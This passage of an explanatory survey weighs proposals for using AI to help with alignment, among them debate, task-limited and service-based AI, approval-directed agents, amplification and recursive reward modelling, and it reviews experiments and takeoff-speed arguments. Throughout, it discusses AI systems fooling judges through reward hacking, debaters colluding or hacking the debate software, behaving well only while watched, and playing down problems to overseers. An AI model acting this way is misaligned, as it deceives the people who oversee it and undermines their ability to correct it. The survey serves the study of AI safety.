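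Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory. They replace the human judge with a program H whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single AI has to convince H that the answer to a question q is yes, it must find some evidence x that H accepts:

∃x: H(q, x) = 1

The questions that people can settle in this way form the class NP, which covers answers that may be hard to find but are easy to check, such as factors. In a debate, Alice chooses her first statement, Bob gives whatever reply is worst for her, Alice answers that, and so on:

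∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … : H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here Alice must have a statement that works whatever Bob says next. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially and both sides play perfectly, the same simple judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

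One of the paper's examples is counting primes. There are 18 primes up to 64, but suppose Alice claims 19. Bob makes her give separate counts for 1 to 32 and for 33 to 64. The true counts are 11 and 7, so if hers add up to 19, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and they divide it again in the same way. After six divisions a single number remains, say 57, which Alice must claim is prime. The judge sees that 57 is 3 times 19, so Alice loses. The judge only had to add small numbers and check whether one number was prime. For the numbers up to 2^1000, which has 302 digits, the debate would take 1,000 divisions, although no computer could go through the numbers one by one.

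Debate matters for the argument against asking an AI to do alignment research because neither debater has to share human values. A debater whose only goal is to win will tell the truth if lying is a losing strategy. Irving and colleagues call their PSPACE result an analogy, though, and don't expect real systems to play perfectly or to solve every problem in PSPACE.

In their experiment, they trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from 6 randomly chosen bright pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time. In the debate, both players saw the whole image. The honest player named the correct digit, the liar named another, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had 6. The judge then chose between the two digits. The honest player won 88.9 percent of the time, even though the liar could pick whichever false digit worked best. With 4 pixels, the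 judge's accuracy was 48.2 percent on random pixels and 85.2 percent with debate.

The liar had to name its digit in advance. When it didn't have to commit and could win if the judge made any mistake, the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4 percent with 6 pixels and 59.7 percent with 4. Much of the honest player's success therefore depended on making the liar commit to one digit. The players also couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, so the judge always had some reliable facts. People who debate the safety of an unbuilt AI have far fewer reliable facts to show a judge.

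### What debate assumes

The proposal depends on the paper's central claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question and list many ways it might fail. Judges may prefer what they already believe, lose track of a long debate, or fail to understand its terms. In one thought experiment, the debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long, and one of them, Alice, says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. They narrow the dispute to one small inference, whose logic the judge can check without knowing what the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and ask whether a debater could hide a flaw.

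Probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose Alice describes the likely effects of a policy as a long chain of chance events. Each event may be plausible, like heads on one coin toss, but the whole chain is very unlikely, like a thousand heads in a row, and the story misleads the judge. No single step is wrong, so Bob can't refute the story by pointing to one.

Later theorists worked on the obfuscated argument problem. An argument might have 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong but is no better than Alice at finding the false step. If he has to name one, he will nearly always pick a sound step and lose. In such cases, lying is easier than refuting the lie, even when both sides are equally capable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* credits a newer procedure, prover-estimator debate, with progress on this problem.

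The two systems, which are copies of one model, might also cooperate. If they were capable enough, they could break into the software that runs the debate and make both of them win, or they could manipulate the judge. Irving and colleagues hope that short statements will make manipulation difficult and that either debater would expose the other's attempts in order to win. But this requires training to have given both systems the goal of winning each debate. If they share some other goal instead, neither may benefit from exposing the deception. Debate therefore depends on the two AIs remaining opponents, which is a weaker requirement than sharing human values.

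### Tests on people and weaker models

Debate is meant for situations in which the debaters are more capable than the judge. Most experiments have to imitate this, usually by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that debate has helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Without such an advantage, debate hasn't consistently done better than letting the judge answer without one. This is a serious limitation, because in alignment research the AI's advantage would probably come from better reasoning rather than from a hidden text it can quote.

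Carro and colleagues gave a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, no hidden text and had it argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. People chose between a true and a false statement, then chose again after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers instead, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The experiments used 507 human judgments in total.

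The gain is real, but judges would be right half the time by guessing. Accuracy started below that because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Debate seems to have helped people overcome misconceptions without making them reliable. A weighted vote of several judges did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent accuracy, but that is still far below the confidence anyone would want before running a superintelligence.

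Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that fall could have been chance. Both already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to help. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

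These debaters argued assigned sides and were not trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The judge's approval kept rising, but the model's accuracy eventually fell because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Training thus selected for errors the judge missed, which is the danger of relying on imperfect checkers, and this did not require the model to have a hidden plan.

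The researchers then added a critic, another copy of the model rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones now held roughly steady for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when they rewarded correct answers directly. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

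The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials the judge favoured long answers, so the critic wrote longer criticisms until it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but the limit also prevented the critic from explaining more complicated errors. They think that without some such restriction, debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge.

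They could diagnose the problem because every question had a known answer, which they kept out of the debate training and used only to measure the results. A new alignment proposal has no known answer to check against, so a judge's growing approval could mean that the proposals are getting better or just more convincing.

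## Could the system be too weak or too narrow to be dangerous?

People could ask a weaker machine instead of trying to check a superintelligence's answers. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a response to Armstrong's proposals for restraining a superintelligent AI, asks why anyone would build one at all. An AI of roughly human ability might be enough, and people control the computer it runs on.

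Whether this works depends on whether an AI can materially help people solve alignment at a lower level of capability than an unaligned AI would need to cause a catastrophe. The critics held that helping takes at least as much capability, so any AI worth asking is already dangerous. Proponents held that AI becomes useful first, and that people then have enough time to use it before anyone builds one capable of causing a catastrophe.

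### One scale or several

An AI can improve at some tasks without improving at others. In the 2013 conversation that MIRI published, Steinhardt said people were confident Deep Blue wouldn't create an army of nanorobots, even though its reasoning was hard to follow. Yudkowsky answered that Deep Blue modelled only the chessboard and wasn't powerful enough to reason about anything else.

If an AI can have some abilities without others in this way, the critics have to show that every set of abilities sufficient for useful alignment research is also sufficient for a catastrophe. A single exception would refute them, such as a program that finds errors in proofs but can't plan anything. Proponents have a problem too, because an AI could become very good at breaking into computers, and therefore dangerous, while it was still too poor at research to be useful.

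An AI at "human level" could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that neurons fire perhaps 100 times a second, while a processor of the time performed two billion steps a second. An AI with no more insight than a good engineer might think far faster than one, or run in billions of copies, as in Karnofsky's later example.

The critics had a reason to think U and D go together in alignment research. To judge whether a design is safe, a researcher has to understand the program, know what its makers want, and anticipate how an intelligent system might get around a safeguard. An AI that can work out how another AI would deceive its operators can also work out how to deceive its own. This argument is persuasive for the hardest parts of the work, but much less so for tasks like running an experiment somebody else designed.

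In the same conversation, Yudkowsky doubted that an AI without goals could help people build AI, since he didn't see how it could have design goals. Steinhardt and Amodei replied that programmers already used software to help them, including compilers and the proof assistant Coq. Yudkowsky allowed that a system without goals might be possible, but thought it would take 50 years longer to develop than Friendly AI, because the programmers would have to understand all the algorithms without an AI's help.

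### Yudkowsky and Hanson on takeoff

Even if U is well below D, a sudden takeoff could leave people no time between reaching U and reaching D. Yudkowsky argued for the sudden-takeoff view in late 2008, in blog posts debating the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" is slang for an AI's explosive self-improvement.

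In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A $1,000 bond at 10 percent pays $3,000 in interest over 30 years if the holder spends the interest each year, but grows to about $17,400 if the holder reinvests it. Humans had improved their technology while their brains stayed roughly the same, but an AI that improves itself also gets better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky expected this process either to fizzle out quickly or to explode.

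Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a pile of uranium. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more, one improvement produces about ten in total and the process stops. If each leads to 1.1, the process keeps growing. He thought a gentle takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and called this narrow range the "soft takeoff keyhole".

Readers objected to Yudkowsky's claim that a gradual takeoff would require growth within a narrow range of speeds. One pointed out that the growth rate in the compound-interest equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. Another, Phil, asked how Yudkowsky could decline to predict the growth curve and still rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that people who can't predict an asteroid's path can still know that only a small range of paths would hit Earth. He thought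 the speeds that seem gradual to people were a similarly small range. Phil replied that AI starts out on a human timescale because people do all the work of improving it, possibly for many years. Phil seems to have the better argument, because progress that starts at human speed must pass through human timescales before it becomes faster.

Yudkowsky also described ways in which progress could jump. In one example, an AI is improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. If it then took over poorly defended computers across the internet, it might have 10,000 times as much computing power. He guessed that this might make it only ten times as fast, but the changes would then take five years instead of fifty.

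The most important jump for alignment comes when an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do. Yudkowsky expected the "real FOOM" at about the point when an AI could rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook. Alignment research, at least as MIRI understood it, is largely AI theory. An AI that could do it unaided could probably also design better AIs, so it would reach U just as the intelligence explosion began. Phil read the same passage more hopefully. If the explosion doesn't start until an AI can rewrite a textbook, people might have years or decades of warning. Weaker AIs available during those years might check proofs or run experiments, even if they couldn't produce new theory.

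Hanson doubted that any one project could leap so far ahead. He imagined a company called UberTool, which develops tools that improve one another and keeps them secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson thought this was because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is similar, many people will have access to the intermediate systems.

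Yudkowsky thought the difference was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further progress. A computer mouse helps programmers work, but it doesn't make them more intelligent.

A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* described something close to modern neural networks. The commenter expected an AI's code to be small and already well optimized by people, and its mind to consist of a vast number of learned coefficients that the AI might not understand any better than people did. The AI could still build a better successor, but it would then have to worry about whether the successor was friendly. Another reader replied that building a new AI and improving itself are practically the same thing for an AI.

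### The case for gradual progress

Karnofsky expected teams of people and computers to outdo computers alone, which implies that people will have useful help before any machine can work without them. In his emails to Tallinn, he added that a fast takeoff need not be unsafe. They discussed how computers surpassed people at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting their own code (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky thought the same could happen with prediction, once people understood it well enough to program it. Tallinn hadn't considered this scenario, and wondered whether such a program would be easier to invent than one that improves itself.

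By 2013, Karnofsky accepted that people would have to solve the philosophical problems Yudkowsky cared about, but he expected them to have much better tools for doing so once AI had advanced. He wanted a laboratory where researchers could experiment on a real AI. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size that people could plot on neat charts. But he didn't expect civilization to encounter the problems of a self-improving AI before one existed.

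Christiano (2018) gave the best-known argument that people would meet such problems earlier in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of something before the thing itself, because the worse version is easier to build. An AI slightly less capable than an incredibly intelligent one would, he argued, itself transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the disagreement was about what happens before anyone builds a powerful general AI.

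Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent decades, so "slow" is a misleading word for it. AI Impacts, a research group, lists Christiano's test alongside Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate under Bostrom's definitions.

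World output is also a late signal, because an AI could become dangerous before many businesses have adopted it. A later report from Open Philanthropy instead measures takeoff from the time AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the time it could automate all of them.

Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that people will see problems coming, though. If an AI behaves well only while it expects its operators to catch it misbehaving, its behaviour could change suddenly even if its ability to hide its actions improves smoothly over several versions. Christiano's argument makes it likely that people will have weaker systems to study, but the failure they most need to see may not appear in those systems.

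### How long the interval lasts

Suppose D is eight times U. Capability then has to double three times before a useful AI becomes a dangerous one. If each doubling takes four months, people have a year, which is enough to run experiments and abandon some bad ideas, but they have only six days if each doubling takes two days.

*Why AI may not foom* uses a simple model in which the speed of improvement is the AI's hardware multiplied by the ease of finding further improvements. Twice as much hardware would therefore shorten a doubling time of one year to six months, unless improvements also became twice as hard to find.

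Doublings may also speed up. If the first takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the AI reaches D after seven months (4 + 2 + 1), and all later doublings happen within the eighth month. Yudkowsky thought it would be "really odd" if progress stayed exponential once the improving computers were doing the research, though he said he wasn't literally predicting infinite growth in a finite time.

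So far, the length of task that AI systems can complete has doubled every few months. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is nearly eight doublings in 35 months, or one about every four and a half months.

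Epoch AI, a research group, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Its later figures show a fairly steady rise since then.

The assumption of a gradual takeoff has fit events better so far than the assumption of a sudden one. AI systems have been useful for several years without being superintelligent, and no project has gone from useful to superintelligent in days. Progress has also stayed roughly exponential as AI has taken over some of the research, and AI companies now report that their models write much of their code.

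This doesn't rule out the jump Yudkowsky predicted, because people still direct that research. Christiano's test is also unresolved, since world output has not yet doubled within four years, or within one. METR's measurements can't be used to tell how many doublings separate U from D, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for values above 16 hours.

### Many services instead of one agent

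Drexler's proposal doesn't depend on a slow takeoff. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI research and development as a set of tasks, such as designing a network, training it and testing it for faults. As AI takes over more of these tasks, the technology improves faster, which lets people automate still more. Eventually AI services could do nearly anything people want done, including developing new services. Drexler's slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) equate general intelligence with this automated development of services and treat agents as just one kind of product it can supply.

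*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes such a service as a system that delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time. Drexler's example is translation. A superhuman translator may need to know a lot about the world to translate a joke, but its job ends when it delivers the text. This is a reply to the argument that alignment research requires broad knowledge, because it limits the task rather than the system's knowledge. One service could propose experiments, another could run them and a third could look for flaws, while people decided what to pursue.

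Drexler also has an answer to Branwen's point that people slow machines down. He says people could guide and monitor basic AI research from outside its central loop, and keep closer control over systems that act in the world. But someone who fears that training can produce hidden goals would worry most about a research loop that people watch only from outside.

Armstrong had worried that a tool would favour plans that win people over. Drexler replies that an adviser can assume its client will take an action when predicting the results, so it gains nothing by persuading the client. He concedes that competition may still favour AI systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons. He also says people need to study how to keep combinations of services from behaving like agents, and warns that services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. By then, however,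 the world would already have superintelligent-level services, which he expects to help people control such agents and to give people little reason to build them.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, calls his ideas important but expresses scepticism about many of his conclusions. Yudkowsky had given one reason for scepticism in *Hard Takeoff*, where he argued that a thousand scientists who have between them read all the papers in a field are not equivalent to one scientist who has read them all and can connect their contents directly. He also wrote that four chimpanzees do not make a human. If solving alignment takes an insight that draws on many subjects, a collection of specialists might never have it.

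Companies now sell AI as a service, and most requests are for bounded tasks. But the same large model can translate, write software and discuss philosophy, so users who give it a limited task can't count on it being too narrow to do anything else.

### The critics' own limited machine

Yudkowsky also came to favour a limited AI, though he didn't expect it to be weak. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a general AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. The alternative is an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own, which Bostrom calls a "sovereign".

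The Arbital page gives several reasons why a task-directed AI might be easier to make safe. It can consult its users before and during a task, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Its makers have to describe only how to do that task safely, and can leave out most of what people value. Arbital estimates that these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

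Much of the difficulty remains because the AI still has to be capable of a "pivotal act", which is an act that greatly improves the world's prospects, for example by preventing anyone from building an unaligned superintelligence. An AI that can do this is probably above D. Its makers would be relying on limits to its goals and methods that have to hold against a very capable system.

Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) used the example of an AI that must paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars. The AI has to stop trying once the job is done well enough, unlike the program that controlled Soares's broom. It also has to avoid unnecessary side effects, but Yudkowsky warned that an AI with a naive penalty for these might reorganise the whole universe to minimise its measured impact. And it needs a cautious idea of what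 a car is, so that it doesn't satisfy the order with something that only technically qualifies.

One version, the "behaviorist genie", would understand the material world well enough to invent nanotechnology but model human minds only in very limited ways. The critics themselves proposed this design, which separates abilities that might otherwise increase together. But it would be badly suited to alignment research, which requires an understanding of minds. People could use it to gain time, but they would then have to do the research themselves or build something else to help them. Meanwhile, they would have great power, and the page warns that it might tempt them.

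Christiano wasn't convinced that consulting people made the machine much safer. In the comments, he objected that the machine would have to wait for people at every important decision, and that those people might need advice from other AIs, which would require more human decisions. If each decision requires ten others, and this continues for three levels, people have to make a thousand decisions at the lowest level alone. He suggested that the AI should usually predict what its users would say and only occasionally ask them. He argued that such an AI would fail catastrophically only if it predicted badly or if the original design was already unsafe. He expected most bad predictions to be harmless, since even a mediocre predictor would correctly predict that he wouldn't order it to kill him.

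Yudkowsky thought it more than 50 percent likely that a sovereign would be much harder to build than a task-directed AI. He also didn't trust an AI to predict people's approval instead of asking for it, because an AI searching for plans people would approve might find one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill them. He wrote that Christiano would already have solved Friendly AI in principle if he could specify an AI that did something pivotal and killed nobody unless it got a fact wrong.

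## Could trustworthy AI be built up in small steps?

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people shouldn't depend on a powerful AI they haven't aligned, but he hoped they would never have to. They could first align an assistant too weak to do much harm, use it to help align a slightly more capable one, and continue until they had a trustworthy AI far more capable than themselves. His reply to MIRI's argument was the most detailed of this period. Yudkowsky doubted the plan would work but still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

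### Acting on approval

Christiano described an early version in 2014 in *Approval directed agents*, which imagines a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Unlike the program that controlled Soares's broom, which ranked actions by their results, Arthur ranks them only by what Hugh would think of them, although Hugh's ratings will depend on the results he expects.

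This limits what Arthur can do. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that look good to Hugh, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano's solution was to make Hugh a better judge. Since Arthur only predicts the ratings, it can predict what Hugh would say after hours of thought without Hugh spending those hours. Hugh could also rate the small decisions inside a chess program, such as which line of play to examine next, and billions of sensible small decisions might add up to a much better player than Hugh. Hugh could have assistants too, and Arthur might advise him or even replace him as the overseer of a more powerful successor.

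Christiano thought this design would fail gracefully. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would behave carelessly too, and Hugh would probably notice. By contrast, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it.

Badly chosen ratings can still be dangerous, as Christiano showed with the example of a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing. Arthur must decide whether to drive across, and believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh should instead penalise needless caution only slightly. If he rates an unnecessary detour 0.999, for example, the detour has the higher expected rating and Arthur takes it.

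Yudkowsky feared that an AI would find a plan that people would approve by mistake. To keep Arthur from doing this, Christiano wanted to apply the same rule to Arthur's internal calculations. Arthur would carry out a calculation only because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for weaknesses in his own judgment. But Christiano wasn't sure that anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without also creating goals inside it, and he thought this was probably the most important question to investigate next.

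He was especially uneasy about building AI by searching through possible agents and keeping those that behave well in tests, without understanding how they work. Such an agent may have different goals from the ones it was selected for, just as natural selection favored reproduction but produced humans who want other things. In 2014 he thought it unlikely that people would build a whole AI this way. Modern training is uncomfortably close to it, because it adjusts billions of numbers according to a network's measured performance and gives developers little insight into the result.

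### Amplification and distillation

Christiano later turned the idea of a helped overseer into a training procedure, in which a person H works with an AI assistant X:

1. H takes a question that is too hard to answer well alone and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of X answer the smaller questions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train a new assistant to give that final answer directly.
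5. The new assistant replaces X, and the cycle starts again with harder questions.

The first three steps are called amplification, because they let H and the copies of X do more together than either could alone. The fourth is called distillation, because it compresses the work of the whole group into one fast system. If Xₙ is the assistant after n rounds, then

Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Xₙ))

Suppose a city planner has to choose between two tram lines, A and B, and the first assistant can answer only simple factual questions. In the first round, the planner asks what line A would cost. One copy of the assistant finds two similar lines, another reports that they cost 400 and 440 million euros, and a third points out that line A needs an extra bridge, which would cost about 50 million. The planner averages the two costs, adds the bridge and gets 470 million. Developers then train a second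 assistant on many such worked examples, and it learns to estimate the cost of a tram line in a single step.

In the second round, the planner asks which line the city should build. Copies of the second assistant estimate that line A would cost 470 million and carry 40,000 passengers a day, and that line B would cost 380 million and carry 25,000. The planner decides that the extra passengers are worth the extra cost. A third assistant, trained on many such decisions, learns to compare tram lines directly. It also learns how the planner weighs cost against passengers, without anyone having to write a formula for it.

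If every question splits into three, an answer after two rounds depends on nine of the simplest questions, and after ten rounds on 59,049. The planner only has to split one question and combine three answers at a time. OpenAI, where Christiano worked at the time, said it hoped the result would be a fully automated system that can solve highly composite tasks, even though developers started with no direct training signal for them.

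In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano compared his method to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that had just mastered Go. Its network suggests promising moves. A search uses the network many times to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. DeepMind trained the network to choose the better move without the search, then repeated the process. A reader replied that an arbitrary training step of this kind, called distillation, isn't safe, and that making it safe seemed the hardest part of Christiano's approach.

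Go also has rules that determine the winner, so DeepMind could tell whether the program was improving. A city has no comparable rule for choosing tram lines. In amplification, the only standard for a good answer is the way people split questions and combine the results.

### The 2018 experiments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used five small mathematical tasks to test whether a network could learn without an outside standard. A short program replaced the person who splits the questions.

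In one task, the network receives a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and must predict where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions. The splitting program can look up the effect of a single shuffle, so it can work out two or three shuffles without help. For four shuffles, it uses the network to find where the item is after two, and then where an item in that position goes after two more. Once the network has learned to answer questions about four shuffles directly, the program can use it for eight, and so on.

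| Task | What the network has to find | Requests to the splitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after repeated shuffles | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of one variable in a list of 64 linked definitions | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to the group containing a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | 24,000 |
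| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

The network learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question, but it needed only thousands of examples from the expert of how to split a question, while learning directly from correct answers required tens of millions of examples.

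Christiano and colleagues also saw how errors can build up. Answering a harder question requires several correct answers to easier ones, so the network and the splitting program together were slightly less accurate at one level of difficulty than the network alone was one level below. If each of two partial answers is right 98 percent of the time, both are right only about 96 percent of the time. In these tasks, further training kept the problem under control.

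The experiments provide little evidence about whether alignment would survive the process. Every task had a correct answer and a known way of splitting it, and the network could not gain anything by deceiving the program. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people can split up interesting real problems. They were optimistic that people can, partly because ten copies that do only 10 percent better than one would still be enough to train a better assistant. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't compete for promotion as human colleagues do.

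### Why errors might correct themselves

A small error in the assistant's values might grow over many rounds until the final system's values are quite different from those its makers intended. In June 2017, Christiano explained in *Corrigibility* why he didn't expect this. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they have built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control of it.

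An AI that designs its own successor will normally want the successor to share its preferences. If it has learned a slightly distorted version of human preferences, it will pass on the distortion. A corrigible AI, however, wants the successor to share the preferences of the people it works for. It may not know exactly what those preferences are, but it knows they would like it to find out. Its successor should therefore understand their preferences better than it does.

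Christiano concluded that corrigible AIs form a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that an AI that starts out roughly corrigible would tend to become more so. He compared such a system to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. Developers would still have to watch for large failures that could throw the system out of the ravine, but wouldn't have to worry about every slight deviation.

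Christiano's argument depends on why an AI cooperates. If it accepts correction only because doing so serves long-term goals it shares with people, a small difference in goals could turn it into an adversary. Christiano wanted an AI that accepts correction because people want it to. He thought this would be fairly easy to learn, since a machine doesn't need a detailed understanding of people to predict that they don't want to be lied to. Recognising that a plan would mislead someone should also be easier than thinking up the plan. He expected to see evidence of this long before superintelligence, and expected more intelligent systems to make better predictions.

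Part of this has proved true of language models, which can easily predict that people object to deception. But like Soares's fraudster, an AI may predict that people would object to something and do it anyway.

Some faults might also hinder their own correction. Suppose an assistant learns in training that its operators dislike alarming reports, so it plays down serious problems. It might help them correct many other faults, but it would probably play down this one too, and would train its successor to write the same reassuring reports. Christiano's basin therefore requires faults that interfere with correction to be rare, or visible to someone other than the assistant.

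Christiano admitted that his argument was informal and that some seemingly small changes would throw an AI off course. He also accepted that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against a failure of the learning itself. Yudkowsky had a related worry that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsidered the same principle after becoming more intelligent. Christiano didn't expect a capable AI to reconsider corrigibility like this, because he thought corrigibility would shape how it reasoned rather than be a rule it reasoned about.

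### Helping people judge the next system

Later in 2018, a DeepMind group that included Legg proposed a close relative of amplification in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). It builds on reward modelling, in which people rate an AI's results and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the AI to score highly with the reward model. The group suggested applying this recursively, so that AIs trained this way help people rate the next AI's work.

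One of their examples is an AI that runs experiments and writes research papers. People might find it hard to rate such a paper on their own, so they could first train assistants for narrower jobs, such as checking that the AI ran the experiments correctly and that the paper reports the results accurately. They would then rate the papers with the assistants' help and use the ratings to train the AI researcher. If this works for research in general, it could work for alignment research too.

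The method assumes that an AI can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. The people in charge also have to assess everything that matters. For example, if nobody checks whether a proposed experiment is dangerous, the AI may propose dangerous experiments whenever they make a better paper. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI list what people should assess and another point out what is missing from the list.

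An AI trained on ratings can discover methods that no person would have shown it, but it can also discover flaws in the reward model. Leike and colleagues reproduce an earlier experiment with Atari games in which researchers stopped updating the reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's predicted score kept rising while its actual score collapsed. People can reduce this problem by continuing to rate results during training, so that the reward model is updated as the agent finds new flaws. This works only if people, with their assistants' help, can recognise when the agent is exploiting a flaw.

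Leike and colleagues argue that if the errors stay small enough, every AI in the series will be aligned, by something like mathematical induction, because the first AI is aligned and each aligned AI helps people produce another aligned AI. The researchers don't claim to know whether an assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next AI, or whether developers could set up the training so that mistakes shrank.

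### Imperfect copies

Yudkowsky wrote his objections to Christiano's plan in March 2018 and published them, with Christiano's answers inserted, as *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal*. He warned readers that his objections might rest on a misunderstanding of the plan.

Yudkowsky was most interested in the use of imitation. An AI trained to win people's approval may learn to win it by deceiving them, but an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. However, imitating someone exactly can be harder than outperforming them. He thought it would be easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one whose games an expert couldn't distinguish from that player's own. Similarly, people are far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

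An AI that could perfectly imitate a person would therefore probably have to be more capable than any person. Its makers would need it before they could begin amplification, so they couldn't use amplification to align it. On this view, Christiano's plan is circular in the same way as asking an oracle for a safe design.

Developers could settle for an imperfect copy of a human, but Yudkowsky wanted to know how it would differ from the original. He would have been fairly comfortable with an AI exactly like Christiano but 5 IQ points less intelligent. He wouldn't have trusted one that merely seemed human in conversation, because it could differ from a human in any way people failed to notice.

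Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said his plan didn't rely on it. The copies could make plenty of mistakes as long as they weren't searching for ways to bring about something people didn't want. He hoped to train the copies so that a less intelligent one would be less useful but not less aligned.

Later language models count against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's objection. They could imitate much of human writing and reasoning well before anyone could call them superintelligent. But they don't make the same mistakes as people, and developers usually then train them with rewards, which gives up much of the safety that imitation was supposed to provide.

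The two men also discussed how to catch an AI that only pretended to imitate faithfully. Developers might train a million different predictors, look for cases where they disagreed, and have a real person show which was right. Yudkowsky estimated, without much confidence, that it could take 14 million samples to eliminate a single bad predictor. Each sample was a day of one person's thinking, so the total would be about 38,000 years. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of samples would eliminate each bad predictor. By then he had become pessimistic about the approach for other reasons, and preferred to look for ways to inspect a system's reasoning. He also agreed that the safe method had to be fast, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the project.

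### Aligned parts and the whole

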